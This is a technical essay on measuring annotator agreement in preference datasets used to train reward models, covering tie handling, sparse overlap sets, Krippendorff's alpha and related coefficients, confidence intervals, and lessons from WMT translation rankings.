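Some teams drop weak preferences from their data, as Anthropic did with the weakest ones in HH. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a stricter rule at Meta. Raters marked the preferred response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better", and the team trained its reward model on only the top two levels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only 291 clear preferences out of 673 judgments that named a winner in its main experiments, because raters often reversed slight preferences when they judged the same pair again.

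A single rater's strength label identifies near-ties imperfectly, because some raters will feel strongly about a pair that divides the population, and others will mark a mild preference where nearly everyone would agree.

In the third row, raters can call a pair a tie, and each is assumed to do so for 10% of clear pairs and 40% of close ones. If an analyst excludes every pair that either rater called a tie, 81% of the clear pairs remain but only 36% of the close ones. If the analyst keeps the ties and counts only exact matches, agreement drops to 51%. Half credit gives 69%, close to the 67% the same raters would reach if forced to choose.

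*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports that raters who declared more ties agreed less with the group's ranking, and interprets this as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. These raters may also agree less because they provide fewer decisive comparisons, which makes their rankings noisier even if each tie is reasonable.

Pairing responses from different models can widen the gap in quality between them, although Meta's stated aim in doing so was variety. For Llama 2's training data, Meta took the two responses from different model variants and varied the randomness of the sampling. For Llama 3, it used two different models for each prompt. Wang and colleagues did the same for HelpSteer3-Preference, drawing on 17 models. Both responses can instead come from one model, as in the hardest comparisons for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where even the researchers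 agreed only about 65% of the time.

The MT-Bench study also shows that a judge may be less consistent when two answers are similar in quality. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question twice and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent only 65% of the time, and in 30% of cases it favored whichever answer came first. When it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts were consistent 98.8% of the time.

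A reward model has to score responses from the assistant that the developer is currently training, so Touvron and colleagues collected new labels on the latest versions of Llama 2. Pairs of responses from these versions are likely to be closer in quality than pairs that match a strong model with a weak one, so the more relevant data may have the lower kappa.

### Do better models make agreement fall?

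Better models don't necessarily reduce agreement, because raising both responses' scores equally leaves p unchanged. Agreement falls only if the gaps between scores shrink, as they might if both models now answer a prompt well.

The largest body of evidence comes from Llama 2's training data. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches, using better versions of the model as they became available. The share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that raters more often had to choose between two equally good responses.

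This is good evidence that near-ties became more common, especially since Meta had asked raters to write progressively harder prompts, which might have been expected to keep the responses distinct. But new raters also joined the project, and the published trend is in strength ratings, not agreement. Touvron and colleagues say that raters agree more on distinct responses than on similar ones, so agreement probably fell, though they give no figures by batch.

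Newer data are mixed on whether agreement is declining. The 55.3% agreement on the two best systems in Hwang and colleagues' study is consistent with a decline, as is the earlier finding that GDPval's graders agreed most about the least capable models. But agreement in BigCodeArena and SciArena, both from 2025, ranged from 78% to 87%. Running the programs and pairing unequal models may have raised those figures.

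*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows that a single frontier model can write two clearly different responses to the same prompt. For each pair, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one response with the participant's personal details and one without, and participants called only 18% of the pairs about the same. The researchers had chosen prompts where the details made a substantial difference, keeping 15 out of 100 for each person.

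These results suggest that agreement depends more on how similar the two responses are than on how good they are. A proper test of the trend would have the same raters judge the same prompts with pairs from successive generations of models, without discarding weak preferences or outlying labels. None of these studies did so. The published kappas of HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference can't show whether agreement declines either, because filtering removed many of the pairs where a decline would appear.

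### Equal quality or split tastes?

The value of p does not show whether people are inconsistent or divided. If half the population firmly prefers a short answer and the other half a long one, the pair counts as a near-tie even though everyone has a firm preference.

No agreement statistic calculated from single labels can distinguish a population of indifferent raters from one split into two equal, firm camps. Suppose researchers draw ten raters at random and each labels the pair once. If everyone is indifferent and flips a coin, the number of votes for A follows a binomial distribution with p = 0.5. If the population is split into camps, each randomly drawn rater is still equally likely to choose A or B, so the distribution is the same. Raw agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1 are all calculated from those votes. Adding more raters gives a better estimate of p but does not reveal which case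 produced it.

Other data can separate them:

| Evidence | Everyone indifferent | Two firm camps |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, same pair | Agree 50% of the time | Agree 50% of the time |
| One rater, same pair twice | Agrees 50% of the time | Agrees 100% of the time |
| Tie label | Common | Rare |
| Strength ratings | Mostly slight | Often strong, in opposite directions |
| Two raters, many similar pairs | Agree on about half | Agree on nearly all or nearly none |

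**Repeat labels** are the most direct evidence. Let each rater r have their own probability p_r of choosing A. Then, for any pair,

$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_r)$$

The variance is 0 if all raters have the same probability and 0.25 if half always choose one response and half always choose the other. SciArena's experts in the humanities and social sciences matched their own earlier choices 96% of the time and one another 78% of the time, and the difference implies a variance of 0.09. Individual experts' probabilities would then differ from the average by about 0.30, a substantial difference in taste. The students who relabeled HH data matched themselves 60% of the time and one another 59%, which suggests almost no stable difference between them, although they used a different label format the second time.

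Both estimates have weaknesses. People may remember their first answer, which makes their preferences look firmer than they are, and changing the format makes them look less firm. The 68.0% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't be used in the formula, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and nobody else labeled the same pairs.

Haldar and Hockenmaier urge researchers to collect repeat labels from humans, which MT-Bench lacks, and they collected repeat labels from AI judges. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench examples, with an alpha of 0.563. All of that disagreement is inconsistency, because the same model received the same prompt each time and there were no differences in taste between raters. The human alpha of 0.478 is only slightly lower, so inconsistency plausibly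 explains much of the human disagreement too, though people and models may be inconsistent for different reasons.

Strength ratings are easier to collect, since raters can give them as they make each choice. Zhang and colleagues used them to separate pairs that most raters called a tie from pairs where raters had significant preferences in opposite directions. Pairs with opposing preferences made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Indifferent raters should rarely report significant preferences, so these pairs are the most likely to reflect differences in taste.

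However, strong ratings are not always stable, as the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. Some people also use the ends of a scale more often than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another. A strong rating is therefore better evidence of a stable preference when it comes from someone who rarely gives one.

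A rater's choices across many pairs can reveal their tastes, even without any repeated pairs. If two camps disagree about length, a rater who picks the shorter response in one pair will tend to do so in others. Comparing raters directly requires many shared pairs, and two MultiPref raters share only about 3.5 on average. But each rater labeled about 225 pairs, enough to estimate how often they pick the longer response with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. An analyst could easily distinguish a rater who picks the longer response 70% of the time from one who picks it 30% of the time, provided that they judged similar kinds of pairs.

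Hwang and colleagues looked for patterns like these in their experts' choices. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what makes a good report. This is plausible, but each expert judged at most ten questions in this part of the study, yielding 30 comparisons, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

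All of this evidence depends on developers keeping the original labels. A filter that keeps only the three closest labels, like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, can make annotators appear unanimous about a pair that strongly divided them.

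## How is agreement estimated when most pairs have one label?

Measuring agreement requires at least two people to label the same pair, but most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label. Researchers therefore measure agreement on a small overlap set, where each pair has two or more labels, and assume the result holds for the rest. The estimate depends on how they choose that set, how they weight pairs with different numbers of labels, and how many independent judgments the set contains.

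### One label for most pairs

A second label on an old pair costs about as much as a first label on a new one, and developers usually choose the new pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which trains reward models to reflect how divided people are, draws on one dataset where most comparisons have a single label. Only the small part with two or more labels was useful for this. Jha found that PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with AI models, has no overlap between raters because only one participant rated each conversation.

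The set of pairs with more than one label can be too small to give a useful estimate of agreement. For *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight people judged whether AI-written predictions matched real papers. They gave 400 labels to 340 prediction-paper pairs, but only 30 pairs had more than one rater. Fleiss' kappa on those 30 was 0.135. The totals imply about three labels per pair in this group, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.21. The raters may therefore have agreed no more often than chance.

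Raters' workloads are also very uneven. About 20 people produced some 80% of the early HH data, and five of the 56 *WebGPT* contractors produced around half of that project's data. The WebGPT researchers gave every rater the same set of about 100 comparisons. If all 56 contractors took part, only 10 of the 1,540 possible pairs of raters were among the top five. But if the top five also gave half the comparison labels, two labels drawn at random from the dataset would both come from that group about a quarter of the time. An average over all pairs of raters therefore gives little weight to agreement among the people who did most of the work. Weighting raters by their share of the data would fix this.

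### How an overlap set can mislead

The safest overlap set is a random sample of pairs that raters label during their ordinary work, without knowing that others will label them too. Calibration items can inflate agreement because researchers may choose pairs with a clear answer, and raters may take more care when they know they are being checked. Disputed items can lower it, since a pair that gets a second label because the first rater was unsure is probably harder than average. Early batches reflect instructions that the team may have since rewritten, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer2.

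Quality control can also make a minimum level of agreement a requirement for including labels in a dataset. For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues accepted a batch of labels only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample they checked, which guaranteed the approval rate of at least 90% mentioned earlier.

Analysts can introduce a similar problem afterwards. Jha compared experts with crowdworkers on the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where each group was internally unanimous, and found that they chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Jha calls this rate a floor because unanimous pairs are easier. But the rate drops to 2.5% if the analysis includes all 10,461 pairs and counts a divided group as a tie, because the same reversals, about 265 of them, are divided by a larger total.

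Selecting pairs can also mean selecting raters. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a project in which one rater skipped most passages. Keeping only the passages this person labeled changes the agreement figure, but the change could come from the rater or from the particular selection of passages.

### Alpha with missing labels

Krippendorff's alpha needs no complete table. Suppose four raters label six pairs of responses, choosing left (L) or right (R), and a dash means that the rater never saw the pair:

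| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | L | – | 0 |
| 2 | R | – | – | R | 0 |
| 3 | – | L | R | L | ½ + 1 + ½ = 2 |
| 4 | L | – | R | – | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 5 | – | R | R | R | 0 |
| 6 | – | – | – | L | No comparison possible |

The calculation follows the procedure in Krippendorff's guide:

1. Drop any pair with a single label. Without pair 6, there are 13 labels, six left and seven right.
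2. For each label, find the share of the other labels on the same pair that differ from it. In pair 3, each L differs from one of its two companions and the R differs from both. These shares add up to 4 over the whole table, so observed disagreement is 4/13, or 0.308.
3. Find the chance that two labels drawn from the pool of 13 differ. This is 2 × 6 × 7/(13 × 12), or 0.538.
4. Alpha is 1 − 0.308/0.538, or 0.43.

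Raters 1 and 2 have only one pair in common, which does not matter, because alpha compares labels without regard to who gave them.

Pairs with one label still affect Gwet's AC1 and AC2. *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Gwet, 2015) explains that both coefficients measure agreement on pairs with two or more labels (the overlap set) but estimate chance agreement from all pairs. This makes little difference when choices are coded as left or right and the responses are shuffled, but it can matter when choices are coded by model. Suppose raters agree on 80% of the overlap set, and the new model wins 60% of the time there but 85% of the time in the whole dataset. AC1 is 0.62 if the analyst uses only the overlap set and about 0.73 if they estimate chance agreement from all pairs.

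Missing labels must also be left blank. Filling the gaps in the table with tie labels would lower alpha from 0.43 to 0.07. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), which proposes a framework for items that can have several labels at once, warns against the similar mistake of coding a missing decision as zero. Its simple formulas apply only when every rater labels every item. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) extends alpha to objects marked in images. It treats an image that a rater was never given as missing data, but treats finding nothing in an image as a judgment that others can dispute. Likewise, in a preference dataset, "neither is better" is a judgment, while a pair the rater never received is missing data.

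### Did HelpSteer2 need Cohen's kappa?

Wang and colleagues chose Cohen's kappa for HelpSteer2 over Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Their reason was that the project had about 1,000 raters, who rarely labeled the same samples. That is a better argument for the coefficients they rejected:

| Coefficient | Number of raters | Labels per pair | Must the same raters share many pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
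| Cohen's kappa, weighted or not | Two | Two | Yes |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any | Same number for every pair | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Two or more; can vary | No |
| AC1 and AC2 | Any | Can vary | No |

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures for language research, gives much the same requirements. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies, so two raters need a reasonable number of items in common. In HelpSteer2, three labels on each of 10,681 prompts produce about 32,000 cases of two raters labeling the same prompt. These are spread over nearly 500,000 possible pairs of raters, so a pair shared 0.06 prompts on average. Fleiss' kappa uses only the number of raters who gave each label, so it would have suited the released data if every response kept exactly three scores. Alpha would have suited the data at every stage.

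The published values are probably close to what alpha would have given. Nørregaard and Derczynski note that researchers sometimes use one rater "slot" for many people. If Wang and colleagues did this and assigned people to slots arbitrarily, the labels in each slot would have nearly the same distribution. Cohen's chance term would then nearly match the one alpha computes from pooled labels, and quadratic weights penalize disagreements the same way alpha does when scores are evenly spaced.

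### One set of labels, four agreement rates

When pairs have different numbers of labels, the analyst must also decide how much each pair should count. Suppose 80 pairs have three identical labels each, and 20 disputed pairs have five labels each, split three to two. Five labels form 10 pairs of labels, of which four match, so agreement is 100% in the first group and 40% in the second.

| Weight of each pair of responses | Calculation | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
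|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | (80 + 20 × 0.4)/100 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Number of labels, as in alpha | (240 + 100 × 0.4)/340 | 82% | 0.65 |
| Number of labels minus one | (160 + 80 × 0.4)/240 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Number of pairs of labels | (240 + 200 × 0.4)/440 | 73% | 0.45 |

The last row gives equal weight to every pair of labels. A disputed pair of responses has 10 pairs of labels and an undisputed one has three, so the disputed fifth of the dataset accounts for 45% of all pairs of labels.

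The gap arises because the team added raters only after a disagreement. If the team had chosen the 20 pairs at random, they would have been about as easy as the rest, and all four weights would have given similar results. HelpSteer2 also added two raters after a large disagreement. Its samples averaged 3.41 raters each, which implies that about a fifth of them got the extra labels, almost the same proportion as in the example.

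None of the four rates is a sound estimate of how often two people would agree on a randomly chosen pair. A better estimate uses only the first three labels on each pair, since every pair received those. On each of the 20 disputed pairs, these labels must have split two to one, so one of the three possible two-label combinations matched. All three labels matched on the other 80 pairs, so agreement is (80 + 20/3)/100, or about 87%.

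Equal weighting comes close to this here, but it isn't reliable in general. If raters flipped coins, the first three would be unanimous on a quarter of pairs. If the team then requested two more labels on each remaining pair, equal weighting would give 59% agreement and alpha's weights 54%, when the true rate is 50%. Both are too high because the extra labels can raise agreement on pairs that started split, while pairs that were unanimous by chance never get the labels that might have lowered it. Using only the first three labels on each pair gives the correct 50%, but the dataset must record the order in which labels arrived.

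### Sparse Probability of Agreement

Nørregaard and Derczynski proposed Sparse Probability of Agreement (SPA) in 2022 for datasets where raters label different items. It is a weighted average of $P_i$, the same measure of agreement on one item that Fleiss used:

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{\sum_i k_i P_i}{\sum_i k_i}$$

The weight $k_i$ can follow any of the four schemes in the table above. Items with fewer than two labels drop out.

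The method works because removing a label at random does not change expected agreement. The earlier panel of ten raters split five, three and two, for an agreement of 14/45, or 31%. Removing one label leaves 10, 12 or 13 matches out of 36, depending on which option loses a label. Weighted by probability, these average 11.2 out of 36, which is also 31%. The same argument applies to each further removal until two labels are left. A dataset with labels missing at random therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the agreement in the complete dataset.

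The number of labels on an item must be unrelated to how much raters agree about it. Raters who quit at random don't violate this condition, but raters who skip difficult items do, and so does a rule that adds labels after a dispute. When the condition holds, the choice of weights affects only the precision of the estimate. An analyst can therefore calculate SPA with several weightings and treat a large gap between the results, such as 88% versus 73%, as a warning that the condition has failed.

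Nørregaard and Derczynski tested SPA on four public datasets, covering Reddit posts, media bias, Brazilian stock-market tweets and facial expressions. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the labels and measured how much the estimate varied. The choice of weights had little effect overall. They recommend weighting each item by its number of labels minus one, which reduced the variance for the tweets and the media statements, although equal weights did slightly better on the Reddit posts. Labels were missing only at random in these tests, so the tests measure SPA's precision only when its condition holds.

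The creators of the tweet dataset had written that agreement was "impossible to measure" because annotators had labeled different sets, but alpha could already have measured it. With weights equal to the number of labels, SPA is the same as the observed agreement in alpha for unordered categories. Nørregaard and Derczynski describe this as violating alpha's definition, but Krippendorff's guide uses the same rule, in which two labels either match or don't.

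SPA also leaves out chance correction. Correcting with Fleiss' chance term slightly biases the result, because it uses a ratio of estimates from the same labels. The bias shrinks as the sample grows. For left-right labels with shuffled responses, an analyst can avoid the bias by setting chance agreement to one half.

### Agreement with a second group of raters

An overlap set measures agreement only among the raters a project hired. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) studied what happens when another group labels the same items. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made about four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. For each emotion, the researchers calculated kappa within each city and a "cross-kappa" that compares only labels from different cities.

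| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 |

Raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed fairly well within each city about contentment but not at all between cities, which labels from a single city could not have shown. For awe, agreement between the cities (cross-kappa) is low mainly because raters disagreed within each city. To correct for this, Wong and colleagues divide cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two within-city kappas, which gives 0.69 for awe and −0.06 for contentment.

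The same relationship gives a lower bound on agreement among HH's original raters, even though their labels never overlap in the released data. De Langis and colleagues' new raters had an alpha of 0.25 with one another and a coefficient of about 0.18 with the original labels. If the adjusted figure cannot exceed 1, the original raters' kappa must have been at least 0.18²/0.25, or 0.13, which corresponds to about 56% agreement. This bound is weak and ignores sampling error.

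### Reliability of pooled labels

When a dataset's published label is an average or a majority vote, agreement between individual raters understates how reproducible that label is. Wong and Paritosh (2022) propose in *k-Rater Reliability* to measure agreement between two pooled labels from separate panels. They repeated WordSim-353, a test in which 13 people rate the similarity of 353 pairs of words, twice. Alpha was 0.574 between single ratings and 0.940 between averages of 13 ratings.

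The Spearman-Brown formula from 1910 predicts this increase. If single ratings have reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

For r = 0.574 and k = 13, the formula gives 0.946. Wong and Paritosh found that its predictions closely matched their results even when they estimated r from only two ratings per item.

Preference datasets more often publish majority votes, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for these. Simulated data show that the existing formula can overestimate agreement between majority votes. In the earlier example, where 40% of pairs are clear and 60% are close, kappa is 0.35 for single raters. The formula gives 0.62 for the average vote of three raters, but kappa between the majority votes of two three-rater panels is only 0.44, because a majority vote discards the difference between 3–0 and 2–1.

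Neither pooled figure applies to pairs with one label. If a developer collects three labels for each pair in the overlap set and one for every other pair, the single-rater kappa of 0.35 applies to most of the training data.

### How precise is the estimate?

James recommends publishing a confidence interval with every agreement figure. For agreement A on n independent pairs with two labels each, the 95% margin is about

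$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

The 63% agreement on 320 HH comparisons has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The margin doubles on the kappa scale, so the estimated kappa is 0.26, but the true value could plausibly be from 0.15 to 0.37. Reducing the kappa margin to 0.05 would take about 1,400 pairs.

The 320 comparisons may not be independent. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a typical conversation contains about four comparisons, and the same person makes all of them. If the sample consisted of 80 whole conversations and agreement was correlated at 0.2 within each conversation, the margin of error would grow from 5.3 to 6.7 points.

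This problem is more extreme when many raters label the same few pairs. If 56 people each label the same 100 pairs, they produce 154,000 comparisons between raters. Treating these as independent gives a standard error of about 0.1 points. But in the example with 40% clear pairs, the standard error would be 4.7 points with two labels per pair, and adding raters can't reduce it below 1.9 points because the pairs are a mix of easy and hard.

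The choice of raters also adds uncertainty. Gwet recalculated the standard error for Krippendorff's example with four observers, where alpha is 0.743. The standard error is 0.146 if the result is generalized only to other items rated by the same four observers, and 0.195 if the four are treated as a sample from a larger population of observers. Even the larger figure assumes that new raters would come from the same population. In Wong and colleagues' study, kappa for "contemplation" was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, and resampling within one city would not have predicted the result in the other.

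### Resampling by prompt and by rater

Estimating agreement from rankings takes particular care because the 6 to 36 comparisons in each InstructGPT ranking are not independent. A rater who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

If two raters rank K responses in unrelated random orders, the variance of their agreement rate is (2K + 5)/9 times what it would be for independent comparisons. With nine responses the factor is 2.6, so 36 comparisons carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. With four responses, six comparisons are equivalent to about four independent ones. Differences in difficulty between prompts reduce the effective number of comparisons further.

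Ouyang and colleagues report agreement between InstructGPT's training raters with a margin of 1.5 points, which illustrates the risk of treating comparisons from the same ranking as independent. If the margin is a standard error, it would require about 880 independent comparisons. Two raters who each ranked nine responses to 25 prompts would produce 900 comparisons, but the standard error would be closer to 2.4 points because those comparisons are correlated.

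A bootstrap can account for these links if it resamples whole prompts instead of single comparisons:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until the sample has as many as the original. Keep every comparison that belongs to each prompt drawn.
2. Draw raters in the same way, keeping all of each person's labels on those prompts.
3. Recalculate the coefficient. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

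Resampling prompts accounts for the dependence between comparisons from the same ranking and for differences in difficulty between prompts. Resampling raters accounts for the effect of one person's habits on hundreds of labels. When a resample includes the same rater twice, the analyst must not compare the two copies, because they would agree perfectly and inflate the agreement estimate.

To compare two figures from the same pairs, such as agreement among experts and among crowdworkers, the analyst should use the same resampled pairs for both. An unusually hard sample then lowers both figures, and the interval for their difference is usually narrower than with separate resamples. Jha used shared resamples to compare model rankings based on expert and crowdworker labels.

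With few raters, resampling them gives a very rough interval. Gwet's software instead estimates the raters' contribution to the uncertainty with a jackknife, which leaves out one rater at a time and recalculates the coefficient. This also shows whether the coefficient depends on one prolific rater.

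## What did machine translation learn from low agreement?

Machine translation researchers were ranking systems by human judgment years before RLHF, and their raters agreed poorly too. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly contest since 2006, in which people judge competing systems' translations of the same texts. From 2011 to 2016, pairs of raters had an average kappa between 0.25 and 0.40. The rankings were still fairly stable because each system's score averaged hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

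### From five translations to a league table

WMT's first raters scored each translation separately for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning the translation keeps. The raters agreed poorly with each other and didn't seem to distinguish the two qualities. The organizers introduced ranking in 2007 and used it every year up to 2016 (WMT, 2016).

A rater saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and the outputs of five unnamed systems in random order. The rater ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking became ten comparisons, one for each pair of systems. In an example from *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013), system E comes first, A, B and D share third place, and C comes fourth. Seven of the ten comparisons have a winner and three are ties.

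This made comparisons cheap. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, earned $0.25 for three rankings, or less than a cent per comparison. In 2013 they supplied 664,000 comparisons, and researchers from the competing teams supplied another 280,000.

To turn these into a league table, the organizers calculated each system's share of wins against each opponent, ignoring ties, and averaged the shares. With n systems, the score of system i is

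$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\frac{\text{wins}_{ij}}{\text{wins}_{ij} + \text{wins}_{ji}}$$

This score estimates the chance that a random rater will prefer the system's translation of a random sentence to a random opponent's. In the 2013 French–English contest, scores ranged from 0.322 to 0.638, so even the winner lost more than a third of its comparisons.

### How well did the raters agree?

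The organizers call their coefficient Cohen's kappa, but they calculate chance agreement from pooled labels, as Scott did. The table shows averages over language pairs. The 2010 values come from *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011), the 2011 to 2013 values from the 2013 findings, and the 2016 values from data that WMT released.

| Year and raters | Two raters | Same rater twice |
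|---|---|---|
| 2010, researchers | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 2011 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 2012 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 2013, everyone | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 2013, researchers only | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 2013, crowdworkers only | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 2016 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The 2012 figure for repeated labels excludes Spanish–English, whose kappa of 1.00 came from very little data. The average kappa between raters was 0.37 in 2014 and 0.40 in 2015.

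The 2010 row looks better than the others partly because of how the organizers calculated it. They entered the reference translation as if it were another system, and raters easily agreed that it was best. They also fixed chance agreement at one third, as if ties were as common as wins for either side. Only 16.8% of comparisons were ties, so chance agreement should have been 0.374. Across all the 2010 comparisons, correcting this lowers kappa from 0.487 to 0.454, and leaving out the references lowers it further to 0.403. WMT stopped entering references in 2012, which may explain part of that year's drop in kappa.

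The language pairs also differed a good deal. These are five of the twelve from 2016:

| Languages | Ties | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | 22% | 51% | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Finnish–English | 28% | 53% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| English–German | 17% | 60% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| German–English | 9% | 70% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| English–Finnish | 9% | 70% | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Raters agreed most where they called the fewest ties, as one would expect if near-ties limit agreement. The Czech–English contest included several versions of the same system, entered through a side competition in tuning it, so many of its translations were probably hard to tell apart.

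Raters also often contradicted themselves. In 2016, averaged over the twelve language pairs, two raters gave the same label 59% of the time, and one rater repeated their own label 70% of the time. Most of the disagreement between raters would therefore have remained even if one person had supplied both labels.

In 2013, researchers agreed with each other more than crowdworkers did, especially for English–Czech, where kappa was 0.41 for researchers and 0.08 for crowdworkers. The organizers had already screened the crowdworkers. They included comparisons on which researchers strongly agreed, without identifying them, and rejected people who got more than half of them wrong. A stricter check on the Russian–English data raised kappa from 0.23 to 0.40, but left only 11% of the comparisons. With an even stricter check, kappa fell below 0.40.

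Carelessness can't fully explain the gap. In seven of the ten language pairs, kappa for everyone combined was lower than kappa within either group, which suggests that researchers and crowdworkers agreed with each other less than crowdworkers agreed among themselves. If the crowdworkers had shared the researchers' standard but sometimes clicked at random, agreement between the groups would have fallen between the levels within each group. Bojar and colleagues suspected that the groups had "different mindsets". The groups may also have used ties differently.

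### Were the rankings any good?

The 2011 paper by Bojar and colleagues was the first detailed critique of WMT's system rankings. In one example, two English–Czech systems produced the same translation of "It's not completely ideal." A rater ranked one copy second and the other fifth, and on another occasion ranked them fifth and fourth. By 2015, WMT was showing raters identical translations only once.

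The paper's main complaint concerned ties. At the time, a system's score was the share of comparisons that it won or tied. The last column below follows the paper's proposal to leave ties out:

| System | Wins and ties | Wins only | Wins, ignoring ties (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CU-Bojar | 65.6% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| PC-Trans | 62.1% | 49.4% | 56.6% |

CU-Bojar leads by 3.5 points if ties count as wins and trails by 4.4 points if they count as losses. If ties are ignored, the two systems are practically level. CU-Bojar tied more often, probably because its translations resembled those of other systems.

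Hopkins and May (2013) show in *Models of Translation Competitions* how a team could have exploited the old rule. Suppose systems A and B are equally good. Each wins a third of their comparisons and they tie in another third, so both score 2/3. If B's team enters a second copy of its system, the two copies always tie with each other, and B's score rises to 5/6 although its translations are no better.

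Bojar and colleagues also tried to settle one comparison by hand. CU-Bojar ranked above another system, CU-Tecto, in the official table, but lost to it 37 to 29, with 15 ties, when raters compared the two directly. Each system's main author judged the 63 sentences involved without knowing which system produced which translation. The two agreed on only 56% of the sentences, and each slightly preferred his own system. After four more people rated them, CU-Bojar had 125 votes and CU-Tecto had 118, with three of the six raters favoring each system. More labels would have given a more precise estimate of the difference, but the difference was very small.

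Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, objected that the official rankings contradicted the comparisons they were based on. In the 2011 English–Czech contest, one system beat every other system head to head and still came third. In 16 of the 25 contests Lopez examined, no ranking could match every head-to-head result, because A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. He proposed choosing the ranking that contradicted the fewest votes. Across all the contests, his rankings contradicted 396 votes, compared with 1,140 for the official ones.

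These cycles are less worrying than they look. The worst case was French–English in 2010, with 24 systems and the reference. The 8,294 comparisons averaged about 28 for each of the 300 possible matchups, so chance could easily reverse the result between two similar systems. In Lopez's best ranking for that contest, the largest majority he had to override was six votes.

A ranking that fits the votes most closely may also fit their random errors. Koehn (2012) tested this in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, using simulated systems whose true order he knew. With 15 systems and 10,000 comparisons, ranking by average win share put the worse system ahead in 13% of pairs, compared with 17.6% for Lopez's method. With 50,000 comparisons, the error rate for win shares fell to 6.4%.

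Koehn also suggested reporting a range of ranks for each system and grouping systems whose ranges overlap. For the 2012 contests, 22,000 comparisons separated 13 English–Czech systems into six groups, but 13,000 comparisons left 14 of the 15 French–English systems in a single group. WMT adopted this presentation in 2013. The method probably separates systems a little too readily, because it resamples comparisons individually even though ten of them can come from one ranking.

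### How can unreliable labels produce a reliable ranking?

Suppose that people prefer system A's translation in 55% of comparisons with system B, leaving out ties. A single label is barely better than a coin flip as evidence that A is the better system, but the errors cancel as labels accumulate:

| A's true win rate | Chance that A leads after 100 comparisons | After 1,000 | Comparisons needed for a 95% chance |
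|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 74% | 6,800 |
| 52% | 66% | 90% | 1,700 |
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% | 270 |
| 60% | 98% | nearly 100% | 65 |

These figures assume independent labels. The number of labels needed depends on the square of A's lead over 50%, so WMT could easily separate good systems from bad ones but never quite settled the order of the best ones.

Careless labels slow the task but don't make it impossible. If half of all labels became coin flips, a 60% win rate would shrink to 55%, and the number of comparisons needed would rise from 65 to about 270. Kappa would fall to a quarter of its previous value. When random clicking is the only problem, the number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to kappa. On that assumption, it would have taken about five English–Czech labels from crowdworkers in 2013 to replace one from a researcher. At less than a cent each, the crowdworkers'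 labels might still have been a bargain. But if crowdworkers had a different standard, as the combined kappas suggest, collecting more of their labels would only have measured that standard more precisely.

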